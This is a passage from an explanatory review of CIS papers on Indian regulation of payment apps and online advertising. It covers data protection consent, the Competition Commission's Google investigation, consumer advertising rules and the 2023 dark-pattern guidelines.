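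The authors also recommend adding some "friction" to payment apps, such as a pause in which users check whom they are paying. This could help prevent careless mistakes, but it would need careful design because some disabled users already run out of time.

### The path of an online advertisement

Kharbanda organized the ad tech paper by branch of law, covering consumer protection, data protection and competition in turn. All three can apply to a single advertisement, such as an offer of cheap flights that someone sees on a news site on their phone.

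When a web page loads, its scripts collect data about the reader. Under the DPDP Act, the companies behind these scripts generally need consent first. Kharbanda expects this to cause trouble for sites whose scripts run before the reader consents. The Act also defines personal data as data about someone "who is identifiable by or in relation to such data", and Kharbanda could not tell whether this includes data that identifies a person only in combination with other data. Singapore's law expressly includes such data if the company is likely to have access to the other data. The question is important in advertising, where a company may hold a device number and a list of visited pages but no name.

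The news site then sells the space. Typically, software acting for the site offers the space on an exchange, and software acting for advertisers bids for it, before the page has finished loading. Competition law is relevant because Google provides services to both sides. The Competition Act, 2002 allows a company to be dominant but prohibits it from abusing that position.

In January 2022, the Competition Commission of India took the initial view that Google had done so, in a case brought by the Digital News Publishers Association. The publishers complained that Google dictated how it shared advertising revenue with them and that they depended on it too heavily to refuse. The Commission ordered an investigation. Kharbanda, writing more than three years later, reported no final decision.

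Delays like this are the main weakness Kharbanda finds in competition law. The Commission mostly acts after the harm is done, and by then a smaller rival may have left the market. A government committee proposed a Digital Competition Bill in 2024 that would set rules in advance for the largest companies, as the European Union does. In 2023, Parliament had already closed a loophole that let large companies buy promising start-ups without the Commission's approval because the start-ups had few assets and little revenue. Deals worth over 20 billion rupees now need approval if the start-up has substantial business in India.

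The airline's offer must also be true. The Consumer Protection Act, 2019 includes websites in its definition of advertising, and guidelines issued in 2022 require advertisers to have a reasonable prospect of selling at any bargain price they offer. A false or misleading advertisement that harms consumers can bring up to two years in prison for a first offence. The advertising industry has its own code, but Kharbanda found that it has legal force only on cable and satellite television. It appears to be voluntary online, although Google's and Facebook's Indian companies belong to the body that wrote it.

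When the reader taps on the offer, the airline may claim that only two seats are left, add insurance without asking, or raise the price at the last step. Guidelines issued in 2023 list 13 such "dark patterns", designs that trick people into choices they did not intend. The definition of a platform probably covers advertising exchanges as well as shops.

Kharbanda noticed a contradiction in these guidelines. The main text treats anyone who uses a listed practice as breaking the rules, but the list begins with a statement that it is only for guidance and is not binding. An airline accused of using a listed practice could cite that statement in its defence. The list also includes making privacy settings hard to understand so that buyers give away more data. Its inclusion partly meets CIS's request for the DPDP Rules to deal with dark patterns, at least for purchases.

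Large social media companies must label advertisements clearly. Kharbanda reasons that a user can ask a platform to take down an advertisement that breaks the consumer guidelines, because platforms must make reasonable efforts not to host unlawful material. Kharbanda infers this from two sets of rules read together and cites no case in which such a request succeeded.

### The costs of regulation

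Kharbanda begins the paper with the view that too much regulation may stifle an industry and too little may leave consumers exposed. The paper does not estimate the size of either harm, and its conclusion calls for a "delicate balance", which few people would dispute.

A large consent notice may drive readers away and cost a news site money. But readers are more likely to trust a site they know than an advertising network they have never heard of, so publishers could regain some bargaining power. Small networks that have no direct contact with the public would probably lose out, while Google, Facebook and Amazon can ask their own users for consent.

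A privacy law could therefore strengthen the companies that competition law is meant to restrain. Kharbanda cites American research into the effects of European law as evidence for this, but does not return to it in the chapter on competition, where it would have been a good argument for passing the two reforms together. If the DPDP Act takes full effect while the competition bill is still pending, small advertising companies will bear the cost of obtaining consent and the largest ones will face no new limits.

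The paper also looks unfinished in places. Kharbanda promises summaries of two Indian cases against Google but gives only one. The missing case, brought by a matrimonial website, is the one the Commission had decided. In 2018 it fined Google about 1.36 billion rupees, mainly over Google's search results. A section on the United States stops partway through its first sentence, just after the date 17 April 2025. On that day an American judge ruled that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the ad tech market. CIS published the paper a week later.
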